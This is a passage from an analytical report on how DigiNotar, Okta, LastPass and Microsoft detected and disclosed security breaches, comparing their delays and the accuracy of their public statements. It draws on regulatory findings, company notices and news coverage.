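In its statement of 30 August, VASCO said that DigiNotar had detected the intrusion on 19 July and had since followed "all relevant rules and procedures". This may have been true, since the Dutch government told parliament that no law required security breaches to be reported. VASCO also said that DigiNotar had recently discovered "at least one" false certificate that it had failed to revoke, but didn't mention that DigiNotar had already revoked 332. VASCO expected the impact to be minimal because the affected line of business had brought in less than €100,000 in the first half of the year.

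The worst part of the statement was its assurance that DigiNotar's work for the Dutch government was "completely unaffected". DigiNotar hired Fox-IT the same day, partly to find out whether this was true. It had also known of the intruder's message since 20 July, and if the boast about the domain controller was true, the intruder could reach the government certificate server too. The boast was weak evidence, but it was a good reason to check before reassuring anyone. The statement understated the breach in both senses, because it left out a number that DigiNotar knew and claimed more certainty than anyone had.

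Dutch officials repeated the reassurance. GOVCERT.NL published a factsheet on 30 August, when it still believed that the problem was confined to DigiNotar's own-brand certificates. A day later, a civil servant said there was no doubt about the security of DigiD, the system citizens use to log in to government services. A member of the lower house of parliament later read out that statement in a debate (Tweede Kamer, 2011). A reader commenting on *DigiNotar audit* (Frantzen, 2011), a summary of the case for security staff, wrote that the government had asked Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, to exempt the government's certificates from the block on DigiNotar.

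### The state takes over

On Friday 2 September Fox-IT told officials that the intruder might have compromised the government certificates as well. The national crisis organisation went into action at four that afternoon. This was its first digital crisis, according to the Inspectie Veiligheid en Justitie's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, an official review of the response. Overnight the government took over running DigiNotar's certificate systems, and on 3 September it publicly withdrew its trust in the company. Most of the browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar then did the same.

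Replacing the certificates was harder because tens of thousands were in use, many of them connecting one organisation's computers to another's, and the government feared serious disruption if they all stopped working at once. Two Dutch ministers told parliament in a letter, *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011), that Microsoft had agreed to delay a software update in the Netherlands that would have cut DigiNotar off. The reader on Frantzen's page called the delay "totally irresponsible" while attackers held more than 500 false certificates. The delay did leave Dutch users exposed for longer, but the government had learned of the danger to its own certificates only days before. A warning in July would have given it about six weeks to change suppliers.

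Other customers were no better prepared. The Dutch government (2011) reported in a later letter that the bar association had gone back to exchanging paper with the courts. Notaries and bailiffs went to court to keep their DigiNotar certificates valid until they had new ones, but lost. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September. The company filed for bankruptcy on 19 September and a court declared it bankrupt the next day, three weeks after VASCO had predicted a minimal impact.

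The ministers complained that DigiNotar had never told the state about the break-in and promised a law requiring companies to report such incidents. Even after the news broke, OPTA did not receive the outside firm's 27 July report until December, when the bankruptcy trustee provided it.

### Did DigiNotar know in June?

The ministers also wrote that DigiNotar had detected a break-in on 19 June. If that date is right, the silence lasted 72 days rather than 42. Frantzen and the Dutch trade magazine Computable (2011) repeated the date. In the timeline at the back of the interim report, Prins also lists the discovery "by daily audit procedure" under 19 June, but in the body he gives 19 July, as do VASCO and the final report.

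The June date is almost certainly a mistake, because the daily check found certificates that didn't match DigiNotar's records, and the first false certificate dates from 10 July. The mistake may have started in an early draft, since *Dutch government websites safety not guaranteed* (2011) cited a radio report with the June date two days before the interim report came out.

A second error in the interim report makes DigiNotar look better than it should. In the body of the report, Prins writes that the company discovered and revoked an overlooked Google certificate on 29 July, before the mass interception began. His own timeline and the final report both give 29 August. The server logs confirm the later date, because the server was still returning "good" for that certificate until that evening.

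With these dates corrected, the detection delay was 32 days, from 17 June to 19 July, and the notification delay was 42 days, from then until VASCO's statement on 30 August. The completion delay was only six days if the interim report counts as a substantially correct account. It probably should, since Prins already knew about the 531 certificates, the intruder's access to every certificate server and the roughly 300,000 addresses. DigiNotar deserves some credit for commissioning the report, but the Dutch state published it, two days after taking control.

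## Why did Okta have to revise its account in both 2022 and 2023?

Okta revised its two accounts in opposite directions. In 2022 it warned 366 customers that intruders might have reached their data, then cut the number to two. In 2023 it said an intruder had opened files belonging to 134 customers, then admitted that the same intruder had taken contact details for almost all its customers. Unlike DigiNotar's investigators, who lacked reliable logs, Okta had most of the logs it needed, but in 2022 it waited two months for a contractor's findings, and in 2023 it searched the logs for the wrong entries.

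### How a support file can open a customer's systems

Okta is an identity provider. A customer's employees log in to Okta once, usually with a password and a second check such as a hardware key, and Okta then confirms their identity to email, payroll and any other application the customer has connected. This service is called single sign-on, and The Record, a security news site, describes Okta as a major provider of it.

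After the employee logs in, the browser stores Okta's session token in a cookie and sends it with each later request. A thief who copies the token can use it without the password or the second check until the session expires or someone ends it.

When a customer reports a fault, Okta's support staff often ask for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. Okta's chief security officer, David Bradbury, warned in *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (2023) that these recordings can include cookies and session tokens. Administrators often make the recordings, and they can create accounts and change login rules for the whole company. Okta's support system therefore held working logins to customers' systems, although it was separate from the login service.

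### Two months waiting for a contractor

In 2022 the intruders came in through Sitel, a contractor that did some of Okta's support work. In the timeline Okta (2022) published on 23 March, the first sign of trouble is a 20 January alert that someone had added a password to a Sitel engineer's Okta account from an unfamiliar location. Okta suspended the account 70 minutes later and gave Sitel the details the next day. Sitel hired a forensic firm, which investigated until the end of February and finished its report on 10 March. Okta received a summary on 17 March.

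The intruders, a hacking group called LAPSUS$, had access to Sitel's systems from 16 to 21 January. Okta had blocked one way in but missed that the group had taken remote control of an engineer's computer that was already logged in to Okta's support tools. Okta compared the takeover to a stranger sitting down at an unattended laptop in a coffee shop.

LAPSUS$ published screenshots on 22 March at 03:30 UTC, and Okta connected them with the January incident within 90 minutes. Its first statement, *Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* (Bradbury, 2022), followed about four hours later and described "an attempt to compromise the account" of a support engineer, which the contractor had "investigated and contained". Later that morning, Pacific time, Bradbury called the attempt "unsuccessful" and said that nobody had breached the Okta service and customers did not need to do anything. But he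 also disclosed that an attacker had access to an engineer's laptop for five days. By evening, Okta (2022) said that intruders might have viewed or acted on the data of about 2.5% of its customers.

"Unsuccessful" accurately described the login attempt on 20 January, but it could easily lead a customer to conclude that the intruders had gained no access at all. LAPSUS$ also objected to the word, and The Hacker News (2022) quotes the group asking how it could be unsuccessful to reach a portal that could reset the passwords of about 95% of Okta's clients. The group exaggerated what it could do with the portal. Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) explains that support engineers could trigger a password reset but not choose the new password, so an intruder would also have needed access to the user's email account.

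The internet security company Cloudflare (2022) learned of the breach from a tweet. One of the screenshots showed a Cloudflare employee's email address beside an option to reset the password. Cloudflare suspended that account and reset the passwords of the 144 employees who had changed a password or login device since 1 December. It also compared Okta's logs with its own record of password-reset emails, because it wasn't sure the hacked company's logs were reliable. This took a few hours, and Cloudflare could have done it in January if Okta had disclosed the breach then.

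Okta admitted in the FAQ that it had been wrong not to tell customers then. It said it hadn't recognised the risk and should have "more actively and forcefully compelled information from Sitel". If Okta recognised the breach only when it reached its own conclusion on 22 March, the detection delay was 65 days and the notification delay only a few hours. But Okta had already had the summary for five days, and had known for two months that someone was attacking its contractor.

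### 366 customers, then two

Okta assumed the worst case when it identified which customers might be affected. It searched more than 125,000 entries in its own logs and listed every customer whose account any Sitel employee had opened in the main support tool during the five days. The list had 366 customers, most of them included because of ordinary support work. Okta called this number a maximum and gave each customer a record of what Sitel's staff had done in its account.

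A forensic firm working for Okta later narrowed this down. In April, Okta (2022) reported that the intruders had controlled one workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time they opened two customers' accounts and saw some information in Okta's internal messaging and ticketing systems. They did not manage to reset a password or change any settings.

Okta first counted 366 customers as possibly affected and ended with two, but it was reasonable to publish the first count. On 22 March Okta could tell which accounts Sitel had opened but not which of them the intruders had opened, so any smaller number would have been a guess. Several hundred companies checked their logs, and all but two turned out to have nothing to find. That was a small burden compared with leaving out a customer whose account the intruders had opened. Okta did need to correct that morning's reassurance,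 which it had issued before it finished counting.

Investors sued Okta, alleging that it had played down the breach and that its shares fell almost 11% after the 2.5% estimate and an analyst's downgrade. According to The D&O Diary (2023), a blog on company directors' liability, in March 2023 a judge dismissed the claims about the breach but let the investors amend them. One reason was that they had not alleged that the executives knew of the January incident when they described a breach as a hypothetical risk in early March 2022. Okta later paid investors $60 million, but Bloomberg Law's *Okta Settles Securities Suit Over Merger Fallout for $60 Million* (2024) attributes that settlement to statements about a merger.

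Okta also dropped Sitel and promised to respond faster. In October 2022, less than a year before the next breach began, it declared the promised work complete (Okta, 2022). It had revised its incident procedures, and in an emergency it would contact customers' security staff by email, text message and phone.

### Three customers raise the alarm

The dates for 2023 come mainly from Bradbury (2023), in *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, which Okta published on 3 November.

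| Date (2023) | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 September | An intruder gains access to Okta's support system |
| 29 September | 1Password, a password manager, reports suspicious activity to Okta |
| 2 October | BeyondTrust, a security firm, reports suspicious activity |
| 12 October | A third customer does the same |
| 13 October | BeyondTrust gives Okta an internet address that the attacker used |
| 16 October | Okta uses the address to find the account the intruder controls |
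| 17 October | Okta disables the account and revokes the tokens in the files it knows the intruder took |
| 18 October | Cloudflare detects an attack; Okta finds that its logs lack the intruder's last hours |
| 19 October | Okta finds more stolen files, revokes their tokens and notifies customers |

1Password noticed the breach by chance. TechTarget (2023) reports that a member of 1Password's IT team received an email about a list of administrators they had supposedly requested from Okta, and knew they hadn't requested it.

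The attack on BeyondTrust (2023) left clearer evidence. On 2 October one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file that Okta's support desk had requested. Within 30 minutes someone at a Malaysian IP address was using the session cookie from that file. BeyondTrust's Okta settings admitted administrators only from company-managed devices, so the attacker couldn't open the administrator's console. But the rule did not cover commands sent directly to Okta's API, and the attacker used these to create an account called "svc_network_backup", named to blend in with BeyondTrust's real accounts. BeyondTrust's monitoring raised an alert, and its staff disabled the account before anyone could use it.

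By the next day BeyondTrust had ruled out phishing, because the administrator logged in with a FIDO2 key, which does not work on a fake login page. It had also examined the administrator's computer and found no sign of a break-in. The file was the remaining explanation, so BeyondTrust told Okta's support desk that Okta itself had probably been breached and asked the desk to bring in the security team. It made the case again in calls on 11 and 13 October, but Okta didn't confirm a breach until 19 October.

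### The log entries Okta did not search

Okta investigated for 14 days without noticing that anyone had downloaded the files. When someone opened a file from a support case, Okta's support system wrote a log entry tied to that file. If they went to the system's general "Files" tab instead, it wrote a different type of entry with a different record number. The intruder used the Files tab, but Okta's investigators had started from the support cases and looked only at the entries linked to them.

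The IP address from BeyondTrust let Okta search for log entries of any type that had come from it, which led to a service account that could view and update support cases. Software uses service accounts for routine jobs, so they generally can't have the second login check that a person would get. An Okta employee had saved the account's password to a personal Google account while using a work laptop, and Bradbury thinks the intruder most likely got it from that Google account or from the employee's own device. BeyondTrust had seen the Malaysian address in its Okta logs on 2 October, and it isn't clear why nobody checked it against the support system until the 13th.

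The incomplete search delayed Okta and also misdirected 1Password's investigation. HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency team, relays 1Password's report that, according to Okta's logs, nobody had opened 1Password's HAR file until after the attack, which would have ruled the file out as the source. The later entry was presumably an Okta employee opening the file for ordinary support work. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, Okta assured 1Password that there had been no unauthorised access on its side, and 1Password turned its investigation towards the employee who had uploaded the file. Okta based that assurance on a search that had almost no chance of finding a download made through the Files tab.

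A smaller gap in the logs affected Cloudflare. On 17 October Okta revoked the tokens in every stolen file it knew about, but the logs it was using stopped a few hours before the intruder lost access. It found the remaining files on 19 October. Cloudflare's token was probably in one of them, because attackers could still use it on 18 October to get into two employees' Okta accounts.

### What the customers said, and Okta's answer

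Cloudflare was the harshest critic. In *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* (Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, 2023), it said it had detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and had contacted Okta first. It urged Okta to "take any report of compromise seriously" and to tell affected customers promptly. It also said the attacker kept access to the support system until at least 18 October, a day longer than Okta says. The two accounts are compatible if the attacker was using a token copied earlier, which would not require further access to the support system.

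BeyondTrust complained that it had to keep pressing Okta for more than two weeks, though it also thanked Okta for its openness once the breach was public. Both companies sell the kind of product they say stopped the attack, so they had a commercial reason to tell these stories, but Okta's own timeline confirms the dates. News reports list 1Password among the critics, but it was milder. In *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (2023), its chief technology officer, Pedro Canahuati, gives a factual account, writing that 1Password worked with Okta from 29 September and confirmed the source only on 20 October.

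In The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*, Bradbury defended the delay. He said Okta had started investigating immediately but suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, because those usually cause token theft. He added that Okta had met with both customers repeatedly, but that their initial findings "only got us so far".

This answer is fair for the first few days, since one customer with a stolen token probably does have an infected laptop. It became much weaker on 3 October, when Okta received a second report, from a company that had already ruled out malware and phishing. Both companies had recently sent HAR files to the same support desk. Okta could have asked customers to end any session whose token they had recently uploaded, even though the evidence didn't yet require it to announce a breach. That would have taken customers very little effort,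 and Cloudflare might have avoided the attack of 18 October.

If detection is dated to Okta's own discovery on 16 October, it took 18 days, and notification took another three. If it is dated to the first outside warning on 29 September, detection took one day and notification took 20.

### From 134 customers to nearly all of them

On 20 October Okta's deputy security chief, Charlotte Wylie, told KrebsOnSecurity (2023), a security news site, that the breach affected a "very, very small subset" of more than 18,000 customers. A spokesperson later said Okta had notified about 170 customers. In a public notice that day, Okta said that for any customer it had not contacted, "there is no impact to your Okta environment or your support tickets". On 3 November Bradbury reported that the intruder had accessed files from 134 customers and used stolen tokens to hijack the sessions of five of them.

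Okta told customers in another letter on 28 November (Insurance Journal, 2023), and the public early the next day, that the intruder had also downloaded a report with the names and email addresses of everyone who used the support system. The report left out only customers of a few separate systems, including those Okta runs for parts of the US government. The intruder had run the report on 28 September, the first day of known access, 61 days before customers learned of it.

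Okta had known about the report but misjudged its size. Its investigators had run the same report to see what the intruder got, but with a filter that shortened the list. After publishing their findings on 3 November, they recreated the intruder's reports by hand. Duo's *Okta Says Breach Affected All Support Customers* quotes Bradbury explaining that the file the intruder downloaded was larger than the one from the initial investigation. Without the filter, the report listed every user. The Record's *Okta security breach affected all customer support system users* (2023) reports that a spokesperson did not answer when asked why Okta hadn't considered this earlier.

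There is no sign that Okta knew in October how much the intruder had taken. Its notice of 20 October still understated the breach, because it told thousands of customers they were unaffected when the evidence did not support that. Okta had discovered only two days earlier that its logs were incomplete, and it had not checked that its copy of the report matched the intruder's. It could accurately have told these customers that it had found no impact on them so far. In 2023 Okta counted only the customers for whom it had found a stolen file, whereas in 2022 it had counted everyone it could not rule out.

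Okta then hired Stroz Friedberg, a forensics firm, to check its work. In its closing statement, Okta reported that the firm had found no evidence of malicious activity beyond what Okta had already described. Okta shared the full report with customers and partners but not the public, so outsiders can't judge how thorough the search was. But Okta's two big mistakes in 2023 came from misreading its records, and a second team with the same records had a good chance of catching any other misreadings. If the November account stands, the completion delay was 40 days.

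### Stolen tokens and stolen names

The stolen tokens immediately gave the attacker an administrator's powers at five companies, but Okta could revoke them. The three companies that came forward, 1Password, BeyondTrust and Cloudflare, all reported stopping the attack before it reached customer data.

Cloudflare's *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas) describes how an attacker returned in mid-November with one access token and three service-account logins taken during the Okta breach. These belonged to other services, so revoking Okta sessions had no effect on them. Cloudflare had replaced thousands of exposed credentials but missed these four because it thought they were out of use. The attacker read 202 pages of Cloudflare's internal wiki and gathered 76 collections of source code, which the company assumes were stolen. It then replaced more than 5,000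 credentials and all the equipment in a new Brazilian data centre.

Cloudflare blamed itself for failing to replace the stolen credentials. In CRN's *Cloudflare Discloses ‘Limited’ Impact From Okta Breach*, Okta points out that it had advised customers on 19 October to replace their credentials. Late notice can't explain this second intrusion, since Cloudflare had known about the Okta breach for almost four weeks when the intrusion began.

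The contact details did slower, less certain harm. Names and email addresses help an attacker write a convincing message or impersonate an employee on the phone, but they aren't enough to log in. BeyondTrust (2023) put the list at 18,400 users, although that is suspiciously close to Okta's number of customers, and Okta declined to give a figure. Many of those users were administrators. Attackers had recently broken into the casino companies Caesars and MGM by persuading staff to reset the login checks on Okta administrators' accounts.

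The stolen list showed attackers which accounts to target, because customers signed in to the support system with the same accounts they used for Okta itself. Still, a reader commenting on KrebsOnSecurity (2023) was partly right that the reaction was overdone, since anyone could find the same people on LinkedIn. About 6% of customers, more than 1,000 companies, did not require a second login check for their administrators. In November, Okta urged them to turn it on and said it had no direct evidence that anyone was using the list. Most of those companies had believed for the previous five weeks that the breach did not concern them.

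## How did LastPass's account grow from stolen source code to stolen vaults?

LastPass published five notices about its 2022 breach. In the first two, it told customers that an intruder had taken source code and that their passwords were safe. In the fourth, nearly four months after the first, it admitted that someone had copied a backup of customers' password vaults. Okta customers could end a stolen session with a few clicks, but LastPass customers could not get the copied vaults back and could protect themselves only by changing the passwords they had stored.

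The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, fined LastPass's British company £1,228,283 in November 2025. Much of the detail behind LastPass's notices comes from the ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025). The document relies heavily on letters from LastPass's lawyers, so much of it is the company's own account, though LastPass had a legal duty to cooperate with the regulator.

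### Three keys to the backups

LastPass kept backups of its customer database, including the vaults, on Amazon Web Services (AWS). To download them, a thief needed an AWS access key and a storage key. LastPass kept the storage key encrypted among its source code, so the thief also needed a third key to decrypt it. Four senior employees had that third key in their work vaults.

On 11 August 2022, an AWS alert showed that someone was using a software developer's account to try commands it had no permission to run. LastPass opened an investigation the next day and then hired the security firm Mandiant. An intruder had taken over the developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, which gave the intruder the encrypted storage key.

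On 12 August an attacker used a known flaw in the media program Plex to break into the home computer of an engineer, one of the four senior employees. The attacker installed a keylogger, which records typing, and captured the engineer's master password. The attacker then got past the second login check with a cookie stolen from a device LastPass already trusted. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, as LastPass encouraged staff to do, so the same password opened both. The ICO has no proof that the same people carried out both break-ins, but whoever copied the backups needed keys stolen in each.

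LastPass changed its AWS access keys between 16 and 18 August. It did not hurry to change the storage key, because it believed the intruder couldn't decrypt it. But an attacker entered the engineer's work vault on 19, 20 and 22 August and exported its contents on the 20th, presumably including the new access key. The attacker copied backups from 19 August until 22 September.

LastPass eventually replaced the storage key during a six-week rebuild of its development systems. The ICO gives no date for the replacement, but six weeks from mid-August is late September, about when the copying stopped. LastPass may have locked the attacker out of the backups without knowing that anyone had accessed them.

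### The five notices

LastPass's chief executive, Karim Toubba, signed all five notices. The first four appear together in *12-22-2022* (Toubba, 2022), and the last is *03-01-2023* (Toubba, 2023).

| Date of notice | What LastPass told customers | What the attacker was doing | What LastPass knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 August 2022 | An intruder took source code; no evidence of access to vaults | Copying backups, since 19 August | The stolen code contained credentials, some of them encrypted |
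| 15 September 2022 | The intruder was active for four days in August; passwords are safe | Still copying, until 22 September | Nothing about the second break-in |
| 30 November 2022 | Someone reached "certain elements" of customer information | No activity seen since 26 October | Personal data might be involved |
| 22 December 2022 | Someone copied a backup of vault data; most users need do nothing | Able to guess master passwords in private | AWS had confirmed the copying a week earlier |
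| 1 March 2023 | The theft covered all vault backups and a database of login secrets | As above | The results of a finished investigation |

### "Safe in our care"

In its notice of 25 August, LastPass said that no data in customers' vaults had been compromised, and recommended no action. On 15 September Toubba announced that the investigation was complete. He wrote that the intruder had been active for four days, that there was "no evidence" of access to customer data or encrypted vaults, and that customers' data and passwords were "safe in our care". By then the attacker had been copying backups for 27 days, and would continue for another week.

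There is no sign that LastPass knew this. The attacker used a real engineer's valid keys. According to LastPass's incident report, quoted in IT Business' *Senior LastPass developer's home computer hacked*, investigators at first found it difficult to tell the attacker's activity from legitimate work. The logs recorded the copying, but AWS's alarm system did not flag it.

Even so, LastPass did not have the evidence for such a firm assurance. Its investigators could not establish the full extent of the first intrusion, because the attacker had tampered with evidence on the developer's laptop and a scheduled system upgrade had happened at the same time. Toubba told customers that it was unknown how the attacker had got into the laptop, but he still gave a definite length for the intrusion. He also argued that the development systems were separate from the live service and contained no vaults.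 That was true, but it didn't cover the backups on AWS, which he didn't mention.

He also left out the credentials in the stolen code, which LastPass had listed. The company had decided that the storage key was safe because it was encrypted, and it told customers only about source code and "technical information". The September notice understated the breach by omitting the stolen credentials and by claiming more certainty than the investigation allowed. Customers who knew that a thief had an encrypted key to the backups could at least have asked whether LastPass was replacing it.

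### An alert that went to the wrong team

The attacker finally triggered an AWS alert on 15 October by trying something the stolen account did not normally do. LastPass's security operations centre could not confirm that the activity was legitimate, so it followed procedure and emailed the "AWS-LastPass" mailing list.

LastPass was then separating from GoTo, a sister company. The list included one LastPass engineering director, and everyone else worked for GoTo's AWS team. The two sides were confused about who should respond. A second alert arrived on 22 October, but LastPass's security operations team didn't learn of either until 2 November, 18 days after the first.

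A quicker response might have shortened the attacker's remaining time in the system and could have given customers up to 18 more days to change their passwords. It would not have prevented the vault theft, because the attacker had finished copying the vaults in September. LastPass later added its wider security operations team to the list.

Another 25 days passed before investigators concluded, on 27 November, that the attacker might have reached personal data. The ICO doesn't explain the delay. LastPass notified the regulator and its customers on 30 November. Toubba wrote that the company had "recently detected unusual activity", although the first alert had come 46 days earlier. He added that customers' passwords "remain safely encrypted", which did not tell them whether anyone had copied the encrypted files. LastPass did not admit that vaults had been stolen until 22 December, although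 KrebsOnSecurity (2025) dates that admission to the 30 November notice.

LastPass needed details from AWS, its cloud provider, to confirm that the attacker had copied the backup database. AWS supplied them on 15 December, though it isn't clear when LastPass had asked for them. On 16 December, LastPass's lawyers wrote to the ICO that the company remained confident nobody could read the vaults' contents. LastPass told customers six days later that the attacker had the vaults.

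### Guessing a master password offline

LastPass never receives a customer's master password. The customer's device derives the vault's encryption key from the master password and username, using a deliberately slow calculation that at the time ran 100,100 rounds by default. A thief with a copy of the vault can guess a master password, run the same calculation and see whether the resulting key opens it. LastPass can't block the thief after too many wrong guesses or ask for a second login check.

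The time this takes depends on the password and on the number of rounds:

time = guesses needed × rounds per guess / rounds computed per second

A thief who could make a million guesses a second at 100,100 rounds each would need more than eight billion years, on average, to find a random 12-character password drawn from the 95 characters on an ordinary keyboard. But a 12-character password made from a pet's name, a year and an exclamation mark may be among the ten billion that a thief would try first, and trying all of those would take under three hours. If the account used only a hundredth as many rounds, it would take less than two minutes.

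Customers with weak master passwords therefore needed to change the passwords stored in their vaults, such as the one for their bank, before the thief opened the stolen copy and could use them. Changing only the master password would protect their live account but not the stolen copy, which would still open with the old one. Customers learned of this risk on 22 December, 125 days after the copying began.

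### "No recommended actions"

In the December notice, Toubba told customers who used LastPass's default settings that guessing their master password would take "millions of years" and that there were "no recommended actions that you need to take at this time". He suggested that customers whose master passwords fell short of the defaults consider changing the website passwords they had stored.

The defaults were a 12-character minimum, which LastPass had required since 2018, and 100,100 rounds. The "millions of years" estimate is reasonable for a random password of that length, but LastPass could not make customers choose one at random. The estimate was least reliable for long-standing customers. Researchers cited by KrebsOnSecurity found strong indications that LastPass had never moved many older accounts to the newer password rules and protections. Those customers had to read past the reassurance,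 look up their number of rounds and work out that the warning applied to them.

LastPass had also left website addresses in the vaults unencrypted, so a thief could see which customers had accounts at a bank or a cryptocurrency exchange and spend the most computing time guessing their master passwords. Toubba disclosed that the addresses were readable, but his advice did not take this into account.

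UCLA's security office gave stronger advice on the same day. In *12/22/22* (2022), it told all campus users to change their master passwords, however complex, and to replace the passwords inside their vaults according to risk.

LastPass had some reason not to tell every customer to change every stored password. Many people store hundreds, and those with strong master passwords would have gained little from changing them all. But LastPass could not see master passwords, so it could not know whose were weak. It could have told everyone to start with email, banking and anything that controls money, and to do the rest later. Instead, it reassured most customers and then added an exception, which made it easy for the people most at risk to stop reading too soon.

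### The fifth notice

On 1 March 2023 LastPass published a much fuller account, with separate advice for consumers and businesses. Cybersecurity Dive reported that business administrators had received it some days earlier. Toubba accepted criticism of the earlier communications and took "full responsibility", but also pointed to "difficult trade-offs" during a long investigation.

He also corrected an assurance he had given to businesses that use federated login, in which employees sign in through their employer and LastPass creates a hidden master password for them. LastPass makes that password from two or more random strings, which are far too long to guess and are stored in different places. In December he had told these businesses that the attacker did not have the strings and that they needed to take no additional action. In March he disclosed that the attacker had copied a database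 containing one of the strings, along with the key to decrypt that database. The same database held the secrets from which LastPass's authenticator app generates login codes.

LastPass's delays depend on whether the two break-ins count as one breach, and on when it recognised the second.

| Way of counting | Detection delay | Notification delay | Completion delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault theft, recognised when the security team saw the alerts | 82 days | 28 days | 91 days |
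| Vault theft, recognised when investigators suspected a loss of personal data | 107 days | 3 days | 91 days |
| One breach, beginning with the source code | 4 days at most | 14 days | 188 days |

The first row is the fairest measure for customers' passwords, because by 2 November the security team knew that someone was misusing an account in the storage system, even if it did not yet know what they had taken. The last row counts from a notice in which LastPass told customers that their vaults were untouched, so the company looks quick to detect and announce a breach.

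### The cryptocurrency thefts

Some LastPass customers had stored a seed phrase in its "Secure Notes", a list of words that gives anyone who has it control of a cryptocurrency wallet. An owner whose seed phrase is stolen can't change it and has to move the money to a new wallet.

In September 2023 KrebsOnSecurity published research by Nick Bax and Taylor Monahan, who had investigated six-figure thefts from dozens of people. They found none of the usual signs of such a theft, such as a hijacked email account or phone number. Every victim had stored a seed phrase in LastPass before the breach, and the thieves moved the money in similar ways. Many victims also had old accounts with fairly simple master passwords, as one would expect if the thieves were guessing passwords to open the vaults.

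American investigators reached a similar conclusion about a much larger theft, of $150 million on 30 January 2024. In a March 2025 court filing quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, a Secret Service agent wrote that there was "probable cause" to believe that the attackers who breached an online password manager had used a password stored there to rob the victim. The agent relied on conversations with the FBI about other victims, the scale of the theft and how quickly the money moved. Probable cause is a much lower standard than proof at a trial, and the agent did not describe anyone decrypting a vault.

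TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, followed more than $35 million in stolen funds, including about $7 million from a wave it identified in September 2025. *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* describes how the company's analysts found the same technical traits in the thieves' transactions. They then matched deposits into a mixing service, which pools many people's coins to hide their origin, with withdrawals of similar size and timing. Much of the money ended up at Russian exchanges. This is useful evidence that the same group laundered money from many thefts, but it doesn't show how the group got the seed phrases, and TRM Labs doesn't identify who broke into LastPass.

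LastPass replied in 2025 that its law enforcement partners had shown it no "conclusive evidence" connecting any cryptocurrency theft to the breach. The evidence does not establish that LastPass covered up the extent of the attack, as the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT alleged in a post reproduced by Security Affairs. Monahan has a stronger complaint, which is that LastPass could have urged customers to replace their stored secrets and had still not warned them specifically about Secure Notes. Its December advice to people with weaker master passwords mentioned only website passwords, so a reader might not have thought of a seed phrase saved years earlier.

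Notices did not always reach the people who used the vaults. A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity wrote that their employer gave every employee a LastPass account but never passed on any of LastPass's recommendations.

The ICO came to a different view from the American investigators. It had seen no evidence that anyone had read vault data in unencrypted form, and found no material damage to customers beyond distress. Its short summary, *LastPass UK Ltd* (2025), goes further and describes the vault data as encrypted "at all times", even after the theft. The regulator could not have known that, because a thief would open a stolen vault on a private machine. Its investigation also covered only individual customers in Britain, who owned about 1.2 million of the roughly 30 million stolen vaults, and the ICO did not discuss the cryptocurrency thefts.

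The American evidence is circumstantial, and LastPass is right that nobody has publicly proved the link. Still, thieves probably opened at least some of the vaults. Another leak might explain a few of the losses, but to explain them all, it would have to have exposed dozens of people who had all kept their seed phrases in the same password manager. In December 2025, LastPass agreed to pay American customers at least $8.2 million, plus up to $16.25 million for cryptocurrency losses, while denying wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg Government's *LastPass Agrees to Reimburse Crypto in Data Breach Settlement* (2025).

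### What the fine was for

The ICO fined LastPass for letting senior staff open work vaults containing critical keys from their own devices, and for letting them link those vaults to personal ones. When it announced the fine, the regulator urged other organisations to restrict access to specific groups of users where they identify risks (ICO, 2025).

The regulator had first proposed a fine of £2,696,745. In its final decision, it rated the failings low in seriousness, partly because it assumed the thief could not use the encrypted vaults and left them out when assessing seriousness. If the American investigators are right, that assumption was wrong for at least some customers.

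The ICO did not base any of its penalty on late disclosure. LastPass had 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the ICO, which counted from 27 November, when investigators first concluded that such data might be involved. By that count, LastPass's report on 30 November was on time. The ICO described the notices to customers in detail but made no finding on whether they were late or misleading.

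## What did Microsoft miss in 2023, and why did a wrong explanation stand for six months?

In June 2023 the US State Department noticed that someone was reading its email and told Microsoft, which ran the email service. Microsoft found that the intruders were signing their own login tokens with one of its keys. In September Microsoft published a detailed account of how they had probably obtained the key. It realised soon afterwards that the account was wrong, but did not correct it until March 2024.

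The intruders were Storm-0558, the Chinese hacking group also linked to the RSA breach of 2011. They got into mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. They targeted the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, among others, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Most of the details come from the Cyber Safety Review Board, which interviewed Microsoft, several victims and rival cloud companies.

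### A consumer key that opened business accounts

Microsoft's mail servers use a public key to check the signature on each login token, so an intruder with the matching signing key can forge a token in any user's name. Microsoft ran separate identity systems for consumers and organisations, each with its own keys. A consumer key should not have opened a government mailbox, and Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it did. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing both sets of public keys in one shared list, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account. Its software library checked that a signature was valid, but not that the key was the right kind for the account. When Microsoft moved its mail system to the shared list in 2022, the developers assumed the library made both checks.

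The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Microsoft replaced consumer keys by hand and only occasionally, then stopped in 2021 after the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage. It had no alarm to alert staff when a key was too old.

Together, the old key and the missing check gave the intruders access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service. Microsoft thinks they limited themselves to a few targets partly to avoid detection.

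### The alarm called Big Yellow Taxi

The State Department's security staff spotted unusual activity on 15 June. The next day, an alert rule they had written themselves, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The rule used MailItemsAccessed, a log of mailbox access. The staff had recorded which applications normally opened the department's mail, so the rule could flag an unfamiliar application or a change in behaviour.

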